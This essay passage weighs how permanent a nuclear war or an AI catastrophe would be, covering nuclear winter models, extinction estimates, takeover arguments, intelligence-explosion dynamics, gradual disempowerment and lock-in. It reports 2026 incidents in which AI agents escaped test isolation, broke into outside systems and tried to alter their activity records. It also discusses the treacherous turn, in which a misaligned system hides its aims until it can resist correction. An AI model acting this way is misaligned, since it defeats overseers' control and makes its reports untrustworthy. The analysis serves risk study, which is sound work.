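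In December 2024 the UN General Assembly also set up a panel of 21 experts to study the physical and social effects of nuclear war, the first such UN study since the 1980s. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, says in *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* that the panel will report in 2027. The panel first met in September 2025. According to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026), the panel heard from governments and campaigners in New York in April 2026 and had another session scheduled in Geneva that September. It has published no findings. Tomonaga is one of its deputy chairs, but his remark about annihilation was his own and came before the panel had done its work.

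### What could last after the soot has gone

In the Canadian model, the soot that reached the highest layer fell to about 37% of its peak in three and a half years. At that rate, about 6% would be left after ten years. The harvest failures would end as sunlight returned, so any permanent loss would have to come from something that happened before then.

The climate itself is one possible exception. Snow and sea ice that spread during the cold would reflect sunlight and could help keep the planet cool. The National Academies mention "long-lasting ice age conditions" as a possibility, but give no likelihood in their summary. This would be hysteresis in the strict sense. An ice age would still leave farmland in the tropics, so it would make recovery harder but not impossible.

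Extinction is the simplest way a nuclear war could be irreversible, but a billion people would survive in Xia's worst scenario, scattered over many countries. Rodriguez judged direct extinction very unlikely even after a war that killed 90% of humanity.

The second route is losing the ability to rebuild. A war between the great powers would destroy many of the places that make machine tools, medicines, fertiliser and microchips, and the famine would kill many of the people who know how to make them. This is more plausible than extinction. But the loss would be final only if no surviving country ever regained those skills, and some of them would start with intact cities.

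Conflict after a nuclear war is harder to dismiss. The world had about 12,500 nuclear warheads in 2023. If countries fired half of theirs, some 6,000 would remain, many of them controlled by governments short of food. Survivors might fight over food or land, or release a biological weapon. *Extinction of the human species* argues that a nuclear war probably wouldn't cause extinction directly, but would badly weaken humanity's response to other threats, such as an asteroid that a ruined world could not deflect. That coincidence hardly matters, since the chance of an impact this century by an asteroid more than a kilometre wide is about 1 in 120,000. A second war or an engineered pandemic within a few decades of the first war seems far more likely, and survivors would face it with their reserves already used up.

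### Refuges in the south, and food without sunlight

Most nuclear-armed states are in the northern hemisphere, where the cooling would be worst. In Xia's model, Australia does better than any other large country, even with 150 million tonnes of soot. Wheat provides almost half of Australia's calories once trade stops, and its wheat yields fall little or even rise in the model. New Zealand also suffers less than most places. A 2023 study by Nick Wilson and colleagues estimated that New Zealand's food exports contain 3.9 times the energy its people need, and would still contain about 1.5 times that need if production fell by 61%.

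Australia and New Zealand together have more than 30 million people, along with universities, hospitals and working governments. Australia has coal, iron ore and steelworks. Ord doubts that a nuclear winter would be an existential catastrophe, largely because he finds it hard to see why such places wouldn't survive with most of their technology and institutions intact.

That may be too confident. In Xia's scenario, no bombs fall on Australia, although it is an American ally with joint military bases. Australia and New Zealand import most of their fuel, and New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022, so harvesters and lorries could stop before the wheat was harvested. Xia and her colleagues expect refugees from Asia, who might bring needed skills or overwhelm the food supply. In the Exeter simulation, around 40% of the long-lived fallout lands in the southern hemisphere, though the dose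 could be small because the fallout would be spread over half the planet. These risks are reasons to expect hardship and perhaps a long industrial decline, but the refuge would fail completely only if all of them turned out badly.

Elsewhere, people might make food that needs little or no sunlight. Florian Jehn and colleagues (2024) simulated seaweed farms in tropical waters after a nuclear war and found that within 9 to 14 months the farms could expand enough to supply the equivalent of 45% of the world's food demand, counting seaweed used for animal feed and biofuel. Other proposals include sugar from wood and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas.

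The main difficulty is feeding people until these foods arrive. If production rises linearly from zero to everything people need over $M$ months, the missing food adds up to $M/2$ months' supply. A country that needs a year to build its factories must therefore have six months of food in store and share it out fairly. If a third of that store burns or spoils, the country must finish the factories in eight months.

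*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines whether the United States could manage this alone. In its main scenario, every crop dies at once, none can grow again, and there are no fish, wild plants or foreign trade to fall back on. That is harsher than any nuclear winter in the models. But the scenario also assumes that nobody has died and that factories and power lines are undamaged, which is very optimistic for a country that might have been hit in a war involving 4,400 warheads. The seaweed plan, by contrast, depends on trade, because it needs ropes, boats and buyers. Emergency food is most promising for countries that escaped the bombing, provided they still have electricity and a government that people obey.

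### Why the estimates differ

Few people have published a probability that nuclear war will end humanity. In 2008 the Oxford researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks. Ord gave his own estimate in *The Precipice*. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked both nuclear specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of forecasting on shorter-term questions. Luke Oman, a climate scientist who had worked with Robock on the 150-million-tonne scenario, answered a narrower question in a 2012 interview.

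| Source | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey, median | Extinction through nuclear war before 2100 | 1% |
| Tournament specialists, median | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 0.55% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe within a century | 0.1% |
| Tournament superforecasters, median | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 0.074% |
| Oman | Extinction *if* 150 million tonnes of soot went up | 0.001% to 0.01% |

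Differences in definition explain little of the spread between the estimates. Ord's definition is the broadest, since it includes a permanent collapse that leaves survivors, yet his estimate is lower than two of the others.

The step from catastrophe to extinction matters more. The 2008 group put the chance of nuclear wars killing at least a billion people at 10%, so their 1% for extinction implies that roughly one such catastrophe in ten would end in extinction. In the tournament, the specialists put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity at 8%, and the superforecasters put it at 4%. Dividing each group's extinction estimate by these figures gives about 7% and 2%, though a ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what any one person believes. Oman's figure for the same step is at least 200 times lower, although he was considering a worse war than most of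 those the others considered.

He was answering a question about climate and food, and he expected people in the southern hemisphere to survive. The others could include a second war, a pandemic among the survivors, or mechanisms nobody has thought of. Some of them may also have struggled to think about very small numbers and written 1% to mean "unlikely". *Extinction of the human species* warns that experts who estimate unprecedented events have little evidence and must rely on their own judgement.

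I trust Oman's reasoning more for direct extinction than for finality in general. If the Los Alamos group is right about the soot, the famine would be much smaller and his estimate should fall further. But their result would do much less to lower the risk from what survivors might do to one another afterwards, which nobody has modelled.

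## The view that an AI takeover would be sudden and final

Some writers think an AI takeover would be final, mainly because the AI system might stay in control and could act against anyone who tried to rebuild. By contrast, soot from a nuclear war would fall out of the sky within a decade or so, whatever the survivors did. These writers have separate reasons for expecting a takeover to be sudden, and someone could accept one set of reasons without the other.

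### Decisive advantage and the single attempt

The standard version of the argument comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a superintelligence as a system that greatly outperforms people in virtually every domain. He modeled a system's rate of improvement as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. If the system begins to supply most of that effort itself, and the difficulty doesn't rise to match, it could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days. A system that reached that level well before its rivals might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world completely.

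Bostrom argued that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, because almost any level of ability can go with almost any goal. He added that very different goals require some of the same intermediate steps. A system built to prove theorems will prove more of them if it has more computers and nobody switches it off or changes its goal. A capable system with a faulty goal would therefore tend to resist correction. While it was weak, it would do better to cooperate, since people would retrain or shut down a system that misbehaved. Bostrom calls the point at which it stops cooperating the "treacherous turn".

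Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply this argument to current methods in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well. They don't write its goals directly, and the goals it ends up with may match the intended ones only on the cases that came up in training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to natural selection, which favoured people who passed on their genes, even though those people's descendants invented contraception. They conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques, everyone will die. They don't claim to know how it would happen, just as someone can expect to lose to a strong chess program without knowing which moves it will play.

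Engineers usually make things safe by learning from failures such as collapsed bridges and exploded boilers. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers would get only one attempt at controlling an AI that could overpower humanity, because they can test their methods only before such a system exists, but the methods have to work afterwards. If the methods fail then, nobody will be left to correct them. A space probe poses a milder version of the problem, because engineers can test it on the ground but can't reach it after launch.

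Grey and Segerie (2025) similarly say in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a review of the field, that learning from failure is impossible by definition for all existential risks. This is true of the final failure, but it leaves open whether smaller failures will come first and whether people could learn enough from them.

### What makes it sudden and what makes it final

A takeover could be sudden because AI capabilities grew too fast for people to respond. Even if capabilities grew slowly, a system that hid its abilities could still surprise everyone by taking over.

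For a takeover to be final, the AI system must be too strong for any coalition of governments, companies and rival AI systems to defeat. Its goals must also stay incompatible with human control, and it must be able to keep itself running. None of these conditions requires speed, but speed makes the first more likely. Suppose one developer is four months ahead of another at today's pace of progress. If progress becomes ten times faster for both, the same four-month lead represents as much progress as 40 months do now, and the follower may be hopelessly behind in ability.

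The third premise is in tension with the claim that a takeover would be sudden. AI systems need power stations, chip factories and the people who run them, so a system that killed everyone this year would soon lose its electricity. It would first need robots, or some other substitute for human labour, to maintain all of this. In the fictional scenario in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the AI works in secret and relies on people's labour until it can do without them. Under Ord's rule that a catastrophe happens at the point of no return, the catastrophe in such a story is the loss of control, which could come years before the extinction.

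### An opponent that prevents recovery

After most disasters, no opponent tries to stop the survivors from recovering. Hiroshima's people could rebuild because the bomb did its damage once. Even a state that falls into a poverty trap faces only feedbacks, which a large enough effort can overcome. In the fold equation, a society stuck at −0.79 when conditions are $a = 0.3$ escapes if people raise $a$ by slightly more than 0.085. An opponent that undid four fifths of their work would force them to do five times as much, and one that undid all of it would keep them stuck for as long as the opponent lasted.

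The argument that scattered survivors are hard to wipe out is also weaker if an opponent is searching for them. Rodriguez's many separate groups have a good chance against a famine because their fates are independent, which would no longer be true if they were being searched for.

Most human conquests ended. Rulers died, heirs quarrelled, soldiers deserted, and the conquered learned to use their conquerors' weapons. An AI takeover might last longer, because software doesn't age and copies of a single system might not quarrel. But nobody has built such systems, so their unity is an assumption. Copies that had learned different things could come into conflict, and people might exploit that.

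### From a takeover to a permanent outcome

In an October 2026 preprint, Sienicki and Sienicki break the route from an AI failure to an existential outcome into separate transitions and insist that each needs its own evidence. They don't estimate how likely any transition is. The table condenses their sequence to five steps and compares the takeover argument with it.

| Step | What the takeover argument offers | What remains open |
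|---|---|---|
| An AI system causes harm in the world | Faulty goals, and reasons to seek resources | How often training produces such goals |
| The harm spreads | Software can copy itself quickly | How much of the physical economy it can reach |
| People fail to stop it | Concealment and decisive advantage | Whether rival systems and governments could combine |
| A worldwide catastrophe follows | People are in the way, or compete for resources | What means the system would use |
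| Survivors cannot recover | An active opponent | Whether it can run without people, and for how long |

If each step had an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the whole sequence would have about a 33% chance of happening. At 95% per step, the chance would be about 77%. Yudkowsky has long objected to this kind of calculation because people who divide a prediction into many steps tend to give each one too low a probability. His objection has some force here because the same superhuman ability would help a system through every step. Someone who accepts the third step should therefore give the fourth and fifth much higher probabilities than they would for an ordinary disaster. But the steps still help locate disagreements, and knowing that a system is far more capable than people isn't enough to estimate every step without also knowing what the system has access to.

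Extinction is the hardest outcome to bring about. People live in very different places and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a process able to devastate global institutions would still need some further mechanism to kill all the survivors. Permanent disempowerment would require less, because the system would only have to stop survivors from regaining influence over their future, not find every one of them. The takeover argument therefore supports lasting loss of control more strongly than extinction, although Yudkowsky and Soares expect both. Loss of control could also happen gradually, without any takeover.

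### How fast AI could improve itself

The strongest recent case for speed is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 28 September 2026), whose authors include senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. It focuses on software because developers can put a better program to work on the next one almost immediately, while new chip factories take years to build. Once AI systems do research as well as experts at about today's running costs, the paper estimates, a single leading developer's computers could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands.

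Whether this leads to an explosion depends on whether the growing workforce outpaces the growing difficulty of finding improvements. One simple way to write this uses $I$ for all the research effort so far, and makes the efficiency of AI software proportional to $I^r$. When AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, the effective workforce is proportional to that efficiency, so

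$$\frac{dI}{dt} = k\,I^r,$$

where $k$ sets the starting pace. If $r$ is below 1, progress slows down. If it is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and above 1 it accelerates. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. They calculate that, if $r$ stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

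That condition is demanding, because in the equation above a tenfold increase in pace requires software to become about 130 times more efficient if $r = 1.9$, and a million times more efficient if $r = 1.2$. If $r$ is low, the trend must therefore hold over an enormous range in which nobody has measured it.

With $r$ above 1, the equation also reaches infinity on a particular date, which no real process can do. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. He stresses how long each pass through the feedback loop takes. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and if every improvement had to wait for a new model, growth could be faster than exponential without reaching infinity on any date. Developers can avoid some of the wait by improving existing models, but Chan and colleagues say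 it is unclear how far that goes. They also call the evidence on computing power mixed. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion.

Experts interpret the evidence very differently. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the subject in July 2025 and reported that some observers expected rapid acceleration, while others saw AI research tools as a mundane extension of existing software. Automation has advanced a great deal since then. Chan and colleagues report figures from Anthropic showing that the share of its research and development that AI systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. They nevertheless judge that the productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed for an explosion,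 though gains from newer systems were probably approaching it.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the best-known opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to bring large changes, but over decades. Inventing a method, turning it into a product and reorganising work around it are different processes, and the last is slow. Factories took about forty years to benefit much from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers.

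Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a system can do from the power it has, which depends on the access people give it. In hospitals or power grids, people extend that access step by step, after trials. A system with dangerous tendencies would have to do many minor jobs before anyone trusted it with a major one, and they expect its faults to show up in those jobs. They think companies have commercial reasons to take such faults seriously. Among self-driving car companies, the more cautious Waymo expanded, while Cruise lost its permit and later its funding after a serious accident.

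Since nobody can predict which danger will arise, they favour a policy of resilience, in which governments strengthen defences that help against many dangers, such as incident reporting, backup systems and wide access to defensive AI. They warn against restricting AI to a few trusted developers, because a failure at one of them could then affect everyone.

Those who expect rapid progress reply that an intelligence explosion wouldn't have to wait for hospitals and factories to adopt AI. Developers use their newest systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues point out that a company could automate much of its research without anyone outside knowing. The slow spread of AI through the economy is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a few companies can change their own work. Another reply, based on the treacherous turn, is that a system hiding its aims would do well in minor jobs, so its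 good record would be poor evidence of what it would do with more power. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this argument too speculative to guide policy.

Resilience is less effective against fast-moving threats. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that speeds up the design of both viruses and vaccines. The virus spreads by itself, but somebody still has to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each person. They expect defence to keep up better in cybersecurity, where software lets both attackers and defenders act quickly.

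They agree with the sceptics on several points. AI might become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general, which would give people more time. Even generally superhuman systems might be held up by experiments and supply chains, and rivals might catch up before any lead became decisive. These concessions matter for finality because whether an advantage is decisive depends on the defences it has to overcome. Each power grid that people can run by hand and each laboratory that checks orders for dangerous DNA raises the level of ability that a takeover would need, even if the opponent tries to get round them.

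### What the incidents of 2026 taught

In July 2026, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 AI agents a set of cybersecurity tests that each was supposed to complete in isolation. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents also tried to tamper with the records of their activity. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* describes a similar failure at Anthropic, whose model Claude left a supposedly sealed test environment and reached the systems of three real companies. The UK's AI Security Institute documented further unauthorised actions by models from both developers.

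Much of what followed fits the normal-technology view. Outside investigators and OpenAI reconstructed what the agents had done and published reports. The failures were limited, and people found them. Developers and researchers began proposing specific remedies, such as running risky tests on networks with no internet connection.

The discovery is less reassuring. According to its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the break-in, four days after Hugging Face, the victim, had disclosed it. The agents' attempts to alter their records evidently didn't prevent investigators from reconstructing the attack, but a more capable system might do so more effectively, and investigators can learn only from the incidents they discover.

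The incidents count against the version of the takeover argument in which badly aligned systems reliably behave well until they can win. These agents had no prospect of defeating anyone, so on that view they should have done nothing suspicious. Instead they misbehaved early and visibly, which gave people a warning. But this evidence may not apply to later systems, which could come to look safer than they are if developers train away only the misbehaviour they catch.

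Yudkowsky and Soares can accept all of this. They never denied that weaker systems would fail in instructive ways, only that the lessons would still hold for a system able to overpower its developers. No contained incident can settle that question directly, but people can check whether the lessons hold from one generation of models to the next. If safeguards developed after one set of failures also restrain much stronger successors, the single-attempt argument becomes somewhat weaker. The early signs are not good, because Chan and colleagues report that recent generations have become harder to oversee.

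### Buying time to correct mistakes

Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, responded to the same events in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, by calling on developers to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI systems were speeding up AI research, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. His second was that a swarm as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

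That disaster would be sharp but, by itself, recoverable. Amodei suggests that the damage could keep growing as systems become more powerful, and his argument that the outcome would be final depends on that growth.

Amodei responds to the single-attempt argument by saying that extra time is more useful now than it used to be. When others proposed a pause in 2023, he saw little use for one, because he thought studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous ones was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study those failures directly. He believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk. His argument assumes that current models resemble the critical ones closely enough for the lessons to carry over, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

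Chan and colleagues argue that faster progress leaves less time to notice a danger, agree on a response and put it into effect. At ten times today's pace, a law that took 18 months to pass would arrive after fifteen years' worth of progress at today's rate. They want governments to prepare by requiring companies to report how much of their research they have automated and by developing ways to pause particular work. But Sienicki and Sienicki note that a response slower than the technology isn't necessarily too late, because restrictions already in place may cover the new behaviour.

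The September paper is cautious about permanence. It describes escaped systems that might form "persistent, difficult-to-contain networks" and mentions extinction only as an extreme possibility. The summary for policymakers, GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, warns that superintelligent systems might "irreversibly escape human control". An escape that is difficult to contain is not necessarily irreversible, and the paper's evidence about the pace of research doesn't directly support either claim.

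Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that developers needed to pace their work on frontier AI, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Governments were less receptive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China.

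At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined possible legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and thought the right choices could make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserted this more than he argued for it.

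Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that Amodei's extra year or two would be enough only if researchers are already close to knowing how to control a superintelligence, and he doesn't think they are. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement. He wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate one, and to resume slowly only if China seems determined to race regardless.

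## The view that AI could end human control gradually

People could also lose control over their future without any AI system seizing it. In one account, years of smaller harms leave society so fragile that a single shock causes it to collapse. In another, the economy and the government depend on people less and less until people can no longer change either one, even though nothing collapses.

### Small harms and a sudden end

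Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024, accepted by *Philosophical Studies*) distinguishes decisive from accumulative AI risk. Decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline, as in the takeover argument. Accumulative risk is the possibility that smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but cause damage as they accumulate.

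She sets her main example in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. A basic income would help, but companies resist the taxes needed to pay for it. Fake recordings are so convincing that people no longer know which sources to believe. Citizens resist government surveillance, and governments respond by increasing it. Criminals have linked household devices into networks that can attack power grids.

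Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out grids on three continents at once. Markets crash and riots spread. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The cyberattack triggers a sudden collapse after a gradual decline, like the earthquake that finishes off a society whose soil has been worsening for a century.

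Societies have lived with propaganda, inequality and intrusive police for a long time, so a critic can ask why the AI versions should add up to an existential catastrophe. Accumulation alone isn't enough. Let $H$ be the amount of unrepaired harm on a scale from 0 to 1, $h$ the new harm each year, and $r$ the share of existing harm that people repair in a year. Then

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = h - rH,$$

and the harm settles at $h/r$. With $h = 0.04$ and $r = 0.2$, it settles at 0.2 and stays there, which could be miserable but isn't a collapse.

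Now suppose that the harm also damages the courts, newspapers and agencies that do the repairing, so that the repair rate falls to $r(1-H)$:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = h - rH(1-H).$$

With the same numbers, the harm settles at 0.28, but it now keeps growing if a shock pushes it past a threshold of 0.72. If $h$ rises to 0.048, the resting level rises to 0.40 and the threshold falls to 0.60, so a shock less than half as large is enough to cross it. Once $h$ exceeds 0.05, there is no resting level, and the harm keeps growing even without a shock.

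As these invented numbers illustrate, Kasirzadeh's hypothesis requires harms that reduce people's capacity to repair them. The loop she describes between surveillance and resistance does this if it weakens democratic institutions, but a privacy breach that a court can stop and compensate for does not. She accepts that not every social harm has existential implications and mentions a weaker version of her idea, "accumulative AI catastrophic risk".

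The weaker version may fit her scenario better. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past societies recovered from collapse by saying that the modern world is far more interconnected, and she cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads fast, but the world economy was growing again by 2021, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent. A lasting failure of the power grids would also stop many of the AI systems that helped cause the collapse, so the survivors might face no active opponent. Whether they could rebuild would depend on much the same things as after other disasters.

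Sienicki and Sienicki warn against assuming that serious AI-related harm means a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Of the final outcomes they distinguish, the main risks in Kasirzadeh's scenario are extinction and the loss of a viable civilisation. People could also lose their say over the future before either happened, while society still functioned.

### Losing control while everything still works

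*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could end human control gradually, without a war, a blackout or an AI system plotting to take power. In a 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagined a similar outcome, in which society gets ever better at pursuing what it can measure, such as lower reported crime, and gradually loses its ability to pursue what people actually want.

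Kulveit and his co-authors think the economy, culture and the state now serve people fairly well for two reasons. First, people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Second, none of them can run without people, so whoever is in charge has to keep enough people alive, trained and willing to cooperate. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that could run without people.

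In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and pay for work has stayed near 60% of it for over a century. If AI systems did the work more cheaply, most people would lose the income that gives them influence as customers. A company that kept people in charge would lose business to one that didn't. Workers and employers would also stop investing in skills they expected AI to replace, which would speed up that replacement.

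The early stages might be pleasant. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise while automation is partial and collapse shortly before it is complete. People could even keep getting richer while losing influence, which Kulveit's team call relative disempowerment. Suppose consumer spending starts at 70% of an economy and grows by 2% a year, while the whole economy grows by 10%. After 35 years, consumers can buy twice as much as before, but their spending makes up only 5% of the economy, so almost everything produced is for somebody or something else.

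In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an apparently wealthy economy. AI-run businesses could outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Food and housing might become unaffordable even if entertainment were almost free.

Culture has a similar safeguard, because ideas and customs have always needed people to hold them and pass them on. An ideology that destroyed the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, select and pass on much of what people read and watch, a harmful idea could spread without that limit. The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies now adopt the same personality with little prompting. Sydney did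 little damage, but it spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states' need for taxpayers, officials and soldiers helped bring about mass education and wider political rights, including in South Korea and Taiwan, which were once autocracies. They cite states that live on oil revenue as an example of what happens when a government needs its citizens less. With AI, a government might also stop needing soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, and it could predict and break up protests before they grew. Norway is a partial counterexample, since it earns a great deal from oil and gas and has remained a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall. But Norway still relies on human officials and soldiers, and most of its people still work, so it doesn't test the whole argument.

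The paper argues that influence between companies, culture and the state can run in either direction, so voters may fail to rein in companies, and a healthy culture may fail to rein in the state. Tobacco companies used their money for decades to shape policy and public attitudes, and AI companies would have much more money. A remedy for one problem can also make another worse. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it protects people from poverty but makes them dependent on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. If the state regulates what AI systems may tell people, it gains power over what voters believe. Giving voters more power over the state would help only if AI-shaped culture had not already manipulated them.

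The gradual routes differ from a takeover, and from each other, in both speed and permanence.

| | AI takeover | Kasirzadeh's scenario | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people lose control | AI systems seize it | Institutions fail together | Institutions keep working but stop needing people |
| Sharp event | The takeover | The trigger and the collapse | None needed |
| What would make it final | An opponent that prevents recovery | Survivors who can't rebuild | People too weak to reverse it |

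*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts both gradual routes under one heading, "gradual loss of control". Its definition requires a critical event that triggers the catastrophe, but in its main example AI takes people's jobs until they can't afford to survive, with no such event. Combining the two routes also obscures a practical difference between them. Backup power and manual controls would help a great deal in Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, but would do little for people who still had electricity but whose votes no longer mattered.

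That example would be a collapse under Steel and colleagues' definition, because most people could no longer meet their basic needs. Relative disempowerment would not be one, since everyone might be well fed. It could still be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense if people permanently lost the ability to choose a better future.

### What could make it permanent

Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence "effectively irreversible", mainly because drift in each system causes more drift in the others. But this feedback can keep people in a bad state only while they are too weak to overcome it. Researchers studying lock-in try to provide the further argument needed to show that people would always be too weak.

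Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman set out the argument in *AGI and Lock-in* (October 2022, according to Forethought's page on Shulman). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. They count a feature of the world as locked in once its long-run outcome, previously quite uncertain, becomes much more predictable.

MacAskill recaps their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose one government or alliance dominates the world and wants its constitution to last forever. It trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce that constitution and puts it in charge of the police and armed forces. The government stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how the system behaves, in many places. Later systems might drift from the original goal as they learn, so the government periodically reloads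 an original copy to check them. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever Americans disagree about what their constitution means.

Past rulers lacked these tools and could not choose the values of the next generation. MacAskill asks what would have happened if Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A later regime might not need to watch its citizens if it could design new people or AI citizens to approve of it, because none of them would rebel.

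Copying protects a goal extremely well against accidents. Suppose there are ten copies, each with an independent 1% chance of being destroyed in any year, and the survivors replace the lost ones every January. The chance of losing all ten in the same year is $0.01^{10}$, and over a million years it is still only about one in a hundred trillion. But suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a successful rebellion, a hostile power or something else defeats every copy at once. The regime would then last about 10,000 years on average. That is far longer than any state has lasted, but short compared with the hundreds of millions of years for which the Earth may stay habitable.

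Permanence therefore depends much more on removing such common threats than on storing the goal safely. MacAskill suggests how each might disappear. AI police could prevent rebellions. A society that had discovered nearly everything would face no more upheavals from new technology. Outside rivals would no longer be a threat if one power ruled the world, or if defence became so much easier than attack that no country could conquer another. Two rivals could also sign a treaty that AI systems enforced on both sides, provided each could verify what the other's systems would do.

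This makes lock-in harder to combine with gradual disempowerment than it first appears. Competition between companies and between states pushes people aside in Kulveit's account, but it also keeps disrupting any existing arrangement. A rival could copy a better method or win over people the leading power had neglected. The most durable regimes MacAskill describes need that competition to end, or at least to settle into a stable balance.

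One possible reply is that the loss of human control could last even if little else did. AI-run companies might rise and fall for ever without any of them handing power back to people, just as dynasties replaced one another for centuries without giving peasants the vote. MacAskill similarly allows that a locked-in society might keep changing, for instance through endless booms and busts. But peasants eventually got the vote in many countries, partly because states needed them as workers and soldiers. So this reply works only if AI systems had made people almost completely unnecessary and no faction ever found human allies useful.

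Lock-in might also leave some people in charge. A dictator, for example, could use loyal AI police to take control from nearly everyone else. Forethought includes such cases because the essay is about what could shape the long-run future, whoever governs it. MacAskill isn't confident that any of these events will happen, but he thinks they are likely enough to matter. His personal estimate is that this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future might be, mostly through things other than extinction or an AI takeover.

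### Whether people would notice and resist

Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team model only the feedbacks that make matters worse and leave out those that slow change down, such as strikes, new laws and revolts. As a result, society in their accounts seems to slide towards catastrophe almost unopposed. He also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and the Chinese government tightly controls how companies use AI.

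Jedlička cites some evidence that people resist new technology. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on the use of AI. More recently, opponents of AI have staged hunger strikes and tried to corrupt the data that developers train on. Jedlička thinks that skilled professionals who lose their jobs may organise better than the weavers did, although current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI.

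The Luddites are an awkward example for him, because they noticed the change, resisted it and lost. He acknowledges that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues could also accept that people will protest, because they claim that protest stops working once a government no longer needs the protesters as workers, taxpayers or soldiers. The timing of resistance therefore matters a great deal, since a general strike would no longer be a serious threat once people did only 5% of the work.

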